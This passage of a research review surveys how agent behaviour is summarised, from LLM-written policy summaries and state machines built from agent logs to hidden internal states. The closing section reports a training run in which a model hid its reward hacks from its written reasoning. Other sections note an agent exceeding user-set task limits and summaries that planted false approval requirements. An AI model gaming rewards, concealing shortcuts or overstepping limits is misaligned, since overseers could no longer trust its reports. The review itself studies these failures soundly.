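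2. Give the log to GPT-4 Turbo, along with a description of the task, and ask for a concise summary of the agent's policy.
3. If the log is too long, summarise it in parts, then summarise the summaries.
4. Generate several candidates and turn each into a vector. Choose the one whose distance from their average ranks in the middle.

Candidates close to the average tend to be general, while those further away contain more detail, so the last step is a compromise between generality and detail. It protects against an odd candidate but not against a mistake that most candidates share.

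Three of the agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One had a wide view, one saw only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random. GPT-4 Turbo described the random agent as having no clear strategy.

### Text against clips

Admoni and colleagues compared these summaries with clips in a study of 192 people. The clips showed 20 moments chosen from 300 runs by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also selects for variety. Participants watched an agent for two minutes and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text summaries higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred them.

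Participants then received one kind of summary for each of the three agents and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. People who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent.

This is the most direct evidence so far comparing merged summaries with examples. People preferred the merged summary, but it didn't measurably improve their understanding. The test may have favoured the clips, since matching a video to a video is probably easier than matching text to a video. It also didn't cover how often the agent fails or what it never does, where a summary of many runs should help most. And because the merged summary was text and the examples were video, we can't tell whether people preferred it because it combined many runs or because it was written. Testing a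 written description of the same 20 clips would have separated these two explanations.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summary from only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave for a turn was an inference. One participant said the agent in the video seemed to turn corners at random and added, "The summary explains why," but the participant had no way to check the explanation.

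### What experts could check

To test for invented claims, the researchers recruited six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. They then judged the points in the generated summary that they had not mentioned themselves. The precision of a summary is

$$\frac{\text{full matches} + 0.5 \times \text{partial matches}}{\text{number of points in the summary}}$$

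A summary with 13 points, of which ten match, two match partly and one is wrong, has a precision of 11/13, or 0.85, because a partial match counts as half. Precision averaged 0.839, and recall, the share of the experts' points that the generated summary covered, averaged 0.840. Recall was below 0.8 for three of the eight agents and precision for two, although Admoni and colleagues write that both were consistently above 0.8. They also describe hallucination as minimal, but the summaries lost about a sixth of the possible credit for precision. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

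The 2025 preprint of *From Actions to Words* includes GPT-4 Turbo's full summary of the agent with the wide view, which contains several errors that a simple check would have caught. Its first sentence refers to 70 runs, but there were only 50. The number 70 appeared in the prompt as the maximum length of a run. The summary later attributes a "limited perception range" to the agent and suggests widening its view. The prompt included a question about the agent's field of vision and mentioned that it might be limited. The short-sighted agent's summary contains nearly the same claim, so on this point the summaries fail to distinguish two agents designed to differ in what they could see.

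The summary also gives no failure rate. The agent ran out of time in 7% of runs. If the 50 logged runs were typical, the chance that none of them did is $0.93^{50}$, or about 2.7%. A policy graph built from the same log would therefore almost certainly have an arrow to "out of time". The experts still gave this agent's summary a precision of 0.864.

The summary with the highest precision, 0.929, described an agent that acted at random in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. According to that summary, the agent often did nothing. But the agent chose uniformly among all its actions, so doing nothing should have been no more common than any other action. Anyone could check the claim by counting actions in the log, whereas a person watching a video has to rely on an impression.

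Readers cannot settle such questions from success rates either. Admoni and colleagues list the claim that an agent "jumps gap consistently" and cite its 100% success rate as support. But agents in MiniGrid cannot jump, and this one walked through a gap in a strip of lava. The success rate shows that it got across, but not how. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) acknowledges the general problem that explanations become harder to check as they become more abstract and fluent.

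### Turning the text back into rules

The language model has a much smaller role in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. It turns a question such as "When will you brake?" into a database query, and ordinary software does the rest. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the answers, but chose a template because the models left out some of the information.

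Here is an invented example. Suppose the query finds a cluster of ten steps in which a car brakes:

| Steps | Speed | Obstacle | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | high | near | dry |
| 3 | high | near | wet |
| 2 | low | near | wet |

If the description has to cover at least 70% of the steps, the first two rows are enough, since they make up 80%. Both rows have the same values for speed and obstacle but different values for road, so the description is "speed is high and obstacle is near".

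A reader will probably take this to mean that the car always brakes in that situation. To test this, the researchers turn each answer into rules. Suppose the recordings contain 20 steps with high speed and a near obstacle, and the car brakes in 8 and swerves in 12. The same condition may appear in the answers for both actions, with a weight of 0.4 for braking and 0.6 for swerving. The rules predict swerving, so they are wrong in the 8 steps where the car brakes. If a state fits none of the conditions, the rules use the nearest condition.

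With two levels for each feature (low and high), the rules gave these average accuracies:

| Task | Possible actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 73.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 41.4% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 75.1% |
| Tilting mobile-network antennas | 3 | 72.6% |

Accuracy improved with better settings and more levels. It averaged 80.2% over the four tasks with five levels, and reached 93.7% in Mountain Car after the researchers also adjusted the thresholds between levels.

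Rules can have high overall accuracy while missing an action. In Mountain Car with two levels and the better settings, the rules were 87.9% accurate overall, but their accuracy averaged equally across the three actions was 62.7%. Rules that never predicted one action could score at most 66.7% on this measure, so the text probably described at least one action poorly. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%.

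The researchers also let the rules control the agent. The rules completed some runs of Mountain Car, but in CartPole the two-level rules earned on average only 17.4% of the highest reward recorded. For the antennas, more accurate imitation did not produce better control, as Bewley also found with driving policies. A version with 80.2% accuracy earned a reward of 0.505 per step, while one with 70.4% accuracy earned 0.544, close to the original agent's 0.554.

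These tests are much stricter than asking experts whether a text sounds right, but the researchers measured accuracy on the same recordings they had used to generate the text, so it may be lower on new states. The answers are also hard to read, averaging about 20 conditions at five levels. The method can test only statements about which action follows which condition. To check a claim such as "the agent turns towards the nearest key", someone would have to define it precisely and count how often it holds in the log. SySLLM's logs contain enough information for this, but Admoni and colleagues relied on people's judgement instead.

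### When an agent reads its own summary

An unsupported statement in a summary can affect the agent itself as well as mislead a person. A language-model agent working on a long task may summarise its progress and continue from the summary after losing most of the earlier history. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of these summaries contained instructions the model had written to itself. OpenAI flagged this in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's.

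The researchers found that a small share of summaries contained statements about permissions or requirements that the task record contradicted. In one example, an agent had described a rejection as a requirement to get approval. The researchers also tested whether such statements affect what the next agent does. With an original summary, the agent that took over asked for confirmation in all four runs, but it never did so after the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to say that no approval was needed.

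This check is more reliable than an expert's impression because it compares the summary with a written record. Without that record, the mistake would be hard to find. A policy graph of the later runs would correctly show the agent stopping to ask for approval, but it would not show that the requirement came from a faulty summary.

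## State machines from the logs of language-model agents (2025 to 2026)

The earlier methods always had states to start from, such as the squares of the frozen lake or the screens of an Atari game. The log of a language-model agent has no such clearly defined states. Each step contains the model's written reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output, and the exact text hardly ever repeats, so someone has to decide which steps count as the same before drawing a graph.

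### What counts as the same step?

The graph we get from an agent's log depends on which steps we treat as the same. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests for a date parser and one fails. It edits the parser and runs the same tests again, and they pass. If we compare only tool names, the two test runs count as the same step, along with every other test run in the log. Comparing arguments as well separates tests of different files, and comparing outputs separates the failure from the pass. We could also compare purposes, since the first run helps to find the bug and the second checks the repair.

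Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, measured how much one such choice matters. They ran agents ten times on each task and merged matching situations across the ten runs, counting what the agent had already learned as part of the situation. In one household task, merging reduced 60 actions to 11 nodes. At the first node, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs took the same action.

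Agents that act more consistently tend to succeed more often. One consistency score counted two actions as the same only if both their names and their arguments matched. On average, it ranked a task the agent usually solves above one it usually fails in 81.1% of pairs, compared with 79.4% when only names had to match. In the household tasks, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of steps, so ignoring the destination hid real differences. In another set of tasks, where the agents used around 200 different commands, matching only names worked slightly better.

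### Loops in single runs

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) build a graph called Graphectory, which has one node for each distinct combination of action and arguments. When the agent repeats an action exactly, its path returns to the old node and forms a loop. A second kind of arrow leads from a folder to the files in it and from a file to blocks of code. These arrows show how the agent moved around the project.

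Each node has a phase: localisation (finding the bug), patching (changing the code) or validation (checking the change). Rules assign the phase from context, so running a test counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation afterwards. Six measures describe the graph's size and shape: the number of nodes, the number of steps between them, the number of loops, the average loop length, the number of folder-and-file arrows, and the largest number of those arrows leaving a single node.

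In one example, two models repaired the same bug in Django, a web framework, so their runs are equal when measured by success rate. Devstral-small took 15 steps, including a failed edit that it repeated, and tested its final patch. DeepSeek-V3 took nine steps and submitted its patch without running a test.

Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs, covering two agent frameworks, four models and 500 GitHub issues. With most models, failed runs had larger graphs with more loops than successful runs, and harder issues also led to larger graphs. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, as its successful runs were also complex because it gathered more context and tested its patches repeatedly. It solved more issues than the weaker models but also showed more of the patterns that the researchers had classed as inefficient searching, such as viewing the same file again.

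A loop in the graph can mean that the agent is making progress or that it is stuck. If an agent makes three different edits and runs the same test after each, the edits are separate nodes and the test is a single node, so the graph has two loops. In another run, the agent tried to edit one file 183 times without success, until it reached its spending limit.

Merging repeated actions also makes the agent's behaviour look more random than it is. In the date-parser example, the test node leads to an edit half the time and to submission half the time, but which one follows depends on the test result. Graphectory stores the result of each visit with the node, so a reader can look it up, but the arrows don't show it.

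### Interrupting a loop

The researchers also built the graph while an agent was working, and warned the agent if it looped, skipped a phase or spent too long in one. They tested this on 86 issues where the agent had repeatedly run into such problems. The share of issues solved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and runs became much shorter.

The comparison is biased towards the monitored agent. Liu and colleagues counted an issue as solved without monitoring only if the agent solved it in all of the two or three problematic runs, but they apparently ran the monitored agent only once. An agent that solves an issue half the time has a 50% chance of solving it in one run and a 25% chance of solving it in both of two runs, so some of the gain would appear even if the warnings did nothing. The share of runs with loops also fell by more than 90 percentage points, but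 the monitor deletes looping steps from the record, which by itself lowers the share. The shorter runs are better evidence that the warnings helped.

### How much does merging shrink a log?

In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) turned the method into an interactive tool and released graphs for the 3,973 of those runs that produced a log. The average log has 35,664 lines, and the average graph has about 35 nodes and 50 arrows. Most of the reduction comes from hiding each step's text until the reader clicks on its node, since merging repeated actions reduces the number of nodes by only 14.7% on average.

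Five people used the tool to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. They got 21 of 25 answers right, compared with 2 of 25 using a command-line viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. A short script could have answered most of these questions. The study didn't test whether people understood an agent's strategy.

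### One machine for many runs

A Graphectory covers one run, and 500 of them are too many to read. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) merges all of an agent's runs into one state machine. The method reduces each step to a short label, usually the tool's name, and gives each label one node. On twelve datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 nodes.

Cho and colleagues report *replay fitness*, the share of steps in a new run for which the machine has a matching arrow. It was at least 99.7% on every dataset. This is a much weaker standard than fidelity, because the machine only has to allow the next step, not predict it. A machine with arrows between all pairs of nodes would score 100%. They therefore also tested shuffled runs on eight datasets, and the machines rejected at least 99.9% of them.

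Cho and colleagues conclude from four language models' customer-service runs that the tools and instructions shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. One state machine built from all four models' runs had a replay fitness of 100% for each model, but it contains the transitions from all four, so it was bound to fit each well. Their better evidence is that separate machines for each model shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions, though models can use the same transitions at very different rates.

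The researchers also tested whether the state machine helped a language model predict an agent's next step. The model was right 27.6% of the time without help, 52.2% with a description of the whole graph, and 65.1% with only the probabilities from the current node and 15 likely continuations. Although the whole graph had only 19 nodes, it apparently contained enough irrelevant detail to make it less useful than the smaller selection.

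### Merging histories with similar futures

In Cho's machines, the last label alone determines the node. An agent that has just read a file is in the same node whether it did so at the start of a run or after a failed test, even if it usually acts differently next in the two cases. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the run to separate such cases.

A language model first proposes categories for the actions and outputs in all the runs and merges those that mean the same thing. It then assigns each step one action category and one output category. An older algorithm called Alergia turns the resulting sequences into a state machine.

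Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, describe a version of Alergia in full. It starts with a tree in which every distinct history has its own node, then looks for nodes to merge. Two nodes can merge only if they have the same label and are followed by each possible next label at similar rates. Suppose a label follows a share $p_1$ of the $n_1$ visits to one node and a share $p_2$ of the $n_2$ visits to the other. The rates count as similar if

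$$|p_1 - p_2| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

The user sets $\varepsilon$, which limits the risk of separating two nodes that really are alike. Their descendants must pass the same test, down to the leaves of the tree.

This is close to bisimulation, in which merged states have the same chance of reaching every other group. Partition refinement starts with large groups and splits them, whereas Alergia starts with separate histories and merges them. Mao and colleagues explain that, with enough data, their version of Alergia recovers the true structure up to bisimulation if the labels seen so far determine the system's state.

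With little data, the test merges almost everything that shares a label. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rates must differ by at least this much to keep two histories apart:

| Visits to each history | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86 percentage points |
| 20 | 61 |
| 100 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 9 |

Suppose the agent makes an edit after 75% of the file reads that follow a failed test, but after only 30% of those at the start of a run. Twenty visits to each history would be too few to tell these two histories apart, though 100 would be enough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned each machine from 20 runs, and a run can pass through a given history only once, so no history had more than 20 visits.

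Rare behaviour is hard to separate for the same reason. If one history occurred 1,000 times and led to a file deletion 20% of the time, and another occurred three times and led to a deletion every time, the 80-point difference would be just under the 83 points needed to separate them. The machine would merge the two, and the three deletions would look like part of the ordinary 20%.

More data can't help if different situations have identical histories. Mao and colleagues tested a simulated slot machine with two kinds of "bar" symbol that looked the same. After two bars, the chance that the third reel would complete the set was 30% with one kind and 5% with the other. Because the algorithm couldn't tell them apart, it learned a single probability of about 7% in the simplest version of the game. A language model that gives one label to two different outputs could cause the same error in ATLAS.

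The test can also keep similar nodes separate. *FlexFringe* (2022) points out that Alergia tests each pair of nodes independently, which can prevent merges and leave the machine larger than necessary. When there are many pairs, some that are alike will fail the test by chance. Cho and colleagues found that Alergia's machines had up to six times as many nodes as theirs, with about the same replay fitness. Measures based on Alergia's nodes also predicted failed runs less accurately on eight of nine datasets, probably because each node had fewer steps to estimate from.

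### Two ways to sort 87,140 steps

*Taxi* sorts steps into a tree of clusters and then draws state machines from them. Its developers tested it on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for vulnerabilities were real or false alarms. The models could read files, search the code and look up known vulnerability patterns, with a limit of 20 steps per run. The data cover 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

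The developers sorted the steps in two ways. The first used text patterns to form 29 groups by what the agent was doing, such as looking for protections, tracing data or recovering from an error. The second sorted steps by tool and then applied k-means to embeddings of their text to form 36 groups, mostly by what the code was about. A step that searches a web form for protections would be grouped with other searches for protections in the first scheme and with other steps about web forms in the second.

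Both schemes are valid, but each hides information that the other shows. Sorting by subject revealed that all four models judged warnings about network security correctly only about a quarter of the time, but were right nearly 90% of the time about code that was third-party or not in production. An agent that dismissed every warning would match the higher figure, since 89% of all the warnings were false alarms. A graph of behaviour would hide the difference between subjects because every node would mix them.

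In the behaviour graphs, Gemini 3 Pro alternated between locating code and reading code away from the flagged line. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed one attempt to recover from an error with another. Claude and DeepSeek tended to look up vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, which the Gemini models rarely did.

The developers also used the transition probabilities to find each model's least likely runs. These runs mostly involved test files, templates and configuration, and in most of them the model correctly dismissed the warning. An unlikely path through the graph was therefore more a sign of an unusual task than of a mistake.

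### Does the step before matter?

Following a path of several arrows through these graphs relies on the Markov assumption that the next behaviour depends only on the current one. We can test this with the kind of entropy that Zahavy and colleagues used to compare their Atari graphs, which measures the uncertainty about the next behaviour given the current one. If the assumption holds, also knowing the previous behaviour will not reduce this entropy.

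On runs held back for testing, uncertainty about the next behaviour was about 4.2 bits without any context, which is like choosing among 18 equally likely behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, like choosing among ten. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. The developers conclude that drawing only the transitions between consecutive behaviours loses little information.

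That conclusion is reasonable for predicting the next step, but the test can miss dependence on earlier steps. Suppose an agent reads either file A or file B, then searches, looks up a pattern, and gives a verdict, which is always "real" after A and "false alarm" after B. Just before the verdict, the current behaviour is always the lookup and the previous one is always the search, so the previous behaviour adds zero bits. The graph gives each verdict a 50% chance, even though the first step completely determines it.

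The 0.02 bits is also an average over all steps. History could provide one full bit at one step in 50, enough to decide between two equally likely options, and nothing at the other steps. The average run has about eight steps, so this could affect about one run in six. The test measures only how much history adds to a given set of labels, not whether the labels are good. A graph with a single node would pass perfectly, because its next node is always the same.

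Other agents clearly depend on their history. For SWE-agent, one of the coding agents in the Graphectory study, Cho and colleagues found 1.07 bits of uncertainty about the next activity given the current one. A model that looked about seven steps back reduced this by more than a third, to 0.69 bits. The two results may not conflict, because the tasks and labels differ and the Taxi test looked only one step further back.

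*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) compares models with one and two steps of memory, penalizing the larger model for its extra parameters, and checks whether the chance of finishing drifts over time. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares the observed transitions over two steps with those that the one-step probabilities imply. Our agent with two files would also pass this test, and would fail only when the comparison reached three steps. A better check is to compare predictions over as many steps as a reader is likely to follow in the summary.

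### Same investigation, opposite verdicts

The Taxi developers counted how often each behaviour occurred in a run and compared these profiles between runs, with 1 meaning identical proportions. Two models working on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings and 0.23 for unrelated runs. The task therefore affected the profile much more than the model did.

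The verdict hardly affected similarity. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed (95% interval 0.009 to 0.034). This difference is about 6% of the gap in similarity between runs on the same warning and unrelated runs. Part of the difference may come from the verdict step itself, since the text patterns sort verdicts by the reasons given.

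In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one then called an unrestricted database volume a vulnerability and the other called it a false alarm. Their paths through the graph would be the same until the last step. The profiles ignore the order of behaviours, so they could miss some differences that a graph would show, but here the order was the same. The models judged the evidence differently, and none of the labels describe how they judged it.

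Reading the agent's reasoning recovers some of this. The developers had a small classification model judge whether the agent was already leaning towards a verdict 60% of the way through each of 1,200 runs. Claude had stated a leaning in about half of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro in about one in six. A stated leaning became the final verdict 90% of the time. Adding these leanings to the labels would let a graph show when a run turns towards one answer, but most runs of the other three models would have no leaning to add until the end.

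The models also made many of the same mistakes. All four misjudged the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one code repository, where the developers suspect that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Even without that repository, shared errors were almost five times as common as expected. This fits the idea that the errors come from poor judgement, since models that investigate well can still misread what they find in the same way.

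### Faults in runs that succeeded

Clusters of steps have been more useful for finding faults that repeat. The Taxi developers describe five cases from their users' own agents, most of which came to light through plain k-means:

| Steps in the cluster | Cause |
|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing | A tool treated valid search patterns as having no match |
| Work outside the task's stated limits | The agent widened an investigation that the user had restricted |
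| Looking up the same fact about the infrastructure | Every run rediscovered information that never changed |
| Trying a missing tool, then giving up | Nobody had installed the tool |
| Failed logins to one service | Someone had revoked the access token |

In the first case, the agents often tried something else and still completed their tasks. The runs that exceeded their limits also counted as successes, and none of the runs with repeated lookups failed. A success rate would therefore not have shown any of the three problems. A few clips probably wouldn't have either, because a single search that finds nothing looks normal, and the fault becomes visible when the same empty result appears across many runs.

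In each of these discoveries, someone noticed a cluster that was too large or too uniform and read the steps in it. They didn't need the arrows between clusters. The cases are anecdotes, and the developers don't report how many harmless clusters people also read, or whether a simple text search for errors would have found the same faults.

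## Different internal states behind the same behaviour (2021 to 2026)

Claude and DeepSeek once investigated a warning in the same way and then gave opposite verdicts. Agents can also match at every recorded step, including the last, and still work differently inside. Suppose two warehouse robots stop at an automatic door that always takes ten seconds to open, and then drive through. One checks a sensor and the other counts to ten. Their policy graphs are identical, and both have a fidelity of 100%. If a new door takes 20 seconds to open, the robot that checks the sensor waits, but the one that counts drives into the door. If someone unplugs the sensor, the robot that relies on it never moves again, while the other carries on as before.

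Both graphs describe the recorded runs correctly. When the states merged into each node have the same future behaviour, a graph predicts perfectly in the conditions that produced the recordings. But the chance of moving from one node to another depends on the environment as well as the policy, so a new door can change it. Damage to the network can also change the actions. If we pooled the runs of both robots, "stopped at the door" would be a single node, and the recordings would give us no reason to split it.

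### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how different goals can produce the same behaviour, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that simply goes right would produce the same runs. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent is still capable in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

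A policy graph of the training runs would be as misleading as clips of the same runs. The predicate "the coin is to the right" is true in almost every state, so a label could read "the coin is to the right and the agent is moving right". If we wrongly guessed that the agent's desire was to collect the coin, the method for estimating intentions would strongly support that guess.

Success rates in the altered levels can also be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it was even partly pursuing the coin. The small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

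More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. A summary also needs varied recordings, but moving the coin in 2% of runs is too little. The example command for CAPS records three runs, and at that rate the chance that none of them has a moved coin is $0.98^3$, or 94%. It would be better to record a separate set of runs with moved coins and compare the two graphs.

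We also have to know what to vary. Moving the coin does not show whether the agent's goal is to go right or to reach the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent's value estimates did not match its actions. These estimates come from the *critic*, a separate part of the agent used to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave the highest values to states beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Some policy graphs, including those from CAPS and from Topin and Veloso's method, use value estimates to group states. For an agent like this one, the groups would partly reflect a goal that its actions do not follow.

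Statistical estimates from recorded games can't replace the experiment of moving the coin. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses such recordings to estimate what would happen if one variable were different and the others stayed the same. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so any estimate for a coin placed elsewhere would be a guess. The method also assumes that the recorded variables include everything relevant. In the paper's strategy game, the variables are counts of units and buildings, which leave out anything the agent's network represents internally.

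### Two goals in one maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of an agent with the same kind of fault. The agent controls a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others.

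Part of this pattern can be seen from the mouse's behaviour alone. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances (such as how far the cheese was from the corner) predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A policy graph with predicates for these distances could show the pattern, but only if we built it from mazes where the cheese was outside its usual area.

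Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, it changed in 11%. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

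A network that had learned only "go to the top right" could have produced much the same training runs, but we would not have expected it to respond to this edit. We could not tell from the policy graph which of the two networks we had.

The edits only partly controlled where the agent went. The researchers scored each target square by the typical probability of a correct step on the direct path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent has a 2.6% chance of taking ten steps without a wrong turn. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

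### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network that was not designed to plan. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of activations, to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either prediction can also be "never". The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

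To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers wrote new ones into the network. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then changed the activations $g$ at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights that the probe uses to detect answer $k$. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

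| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour. However, the results varied widely between sets of random weights, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

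A policy graph based on the board would miss much of this. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plan improved while the board stayed the same, and it could then solve more levels. The agent sometimes planned a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked, but its actions show only the final route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research which found that such agents often pause before acting and that their plans change faster during these pauses, which would look like idleness in a policy graph.

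Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and could read the plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference.

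They also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing channels. Editing one group of channels worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels feed the next action almost directly to the output, so we learn little about planning from this result. Editing channels that represent the future paths of the agent and the boxes worked 88.1% of the time, and this result is more informative about planning.

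Some channels hold plans for later use. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one channel can store the second move until the first is over. Like the position in the fetch-and-return gridworld, the square alone does not show which stage the agent has reached. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of its behaviour on small boards.

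Whether it is safe to group states by board depends on whether the agent has memory. An agent without memory computes its plan afresh from each board, so the same board always gives the same plan. If the agent carries activations from one step to the next, its plan also depends on earlier steps, so the same board can lead to different plans. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared the two kinds of agent in Sokoban and found that those with memory did best with two to four layers, while those without it benefited from more.

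### Same next symbol, different future

Two histories can lead to the same prediction now and different predictions later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a sequence that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started can assign a probability to each of the three positions. These probabilities form a *belief state*, $\eta$. After seeing a digit $x$, the observer updates it by

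$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ while moving from each position to each other position. The bottom of the fraction makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here are three belief states:

| Digits seen | What comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any of the three positions, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
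| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | the random digit | 50% | 100% |

If we group histories by the next digit alone, all three end up in one node. Partition refinement would separate them because it also takes into account what follows. The difference is therefore visible in behaviour if the summary covers more than one step ahead.

Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, distinguish such histories when trained only to predict the next symbol. One of their two main experiments used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states. Distances between states in the network closely followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

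The map worked only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. By the last layer, the network had lost some of the distinctions because predicting the next symbol no longer required them. Clustering by activations from the wrong layer can therefore merge histories with different futures. The Atari graphs used only the last layer before the output, where this risk is greatest.

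*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) repeated the test with more realistic data. A language model produced text while a hidden variable moved among eight states, and a second model learned from it. A linear map could again read beliefs about the hidden state from the second model's activations, but the $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often. The study attributes this difference to the second model's knowledge of how one state limits the next. Most of the result could therefore come from recognising the current state in the recent text.

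### Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention

A language-model agent's written reasoning can be an unreliable record of its internal state. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks* (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacks in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

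If we treat the 26% as the growth in shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who clustered the runs by their written reasoning would see the "shortcut" group shrink by a tenth even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The runs with unmentioned shortcuts would be grouped with honest ones.

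In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was not part of any released model, and the figures may not apply to models trained in other ways. Unlike the two robots at the door, the agents in these runs behave differently, so grouping the runs by features of their solutions can still separate them.

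### When to ignore internal differences

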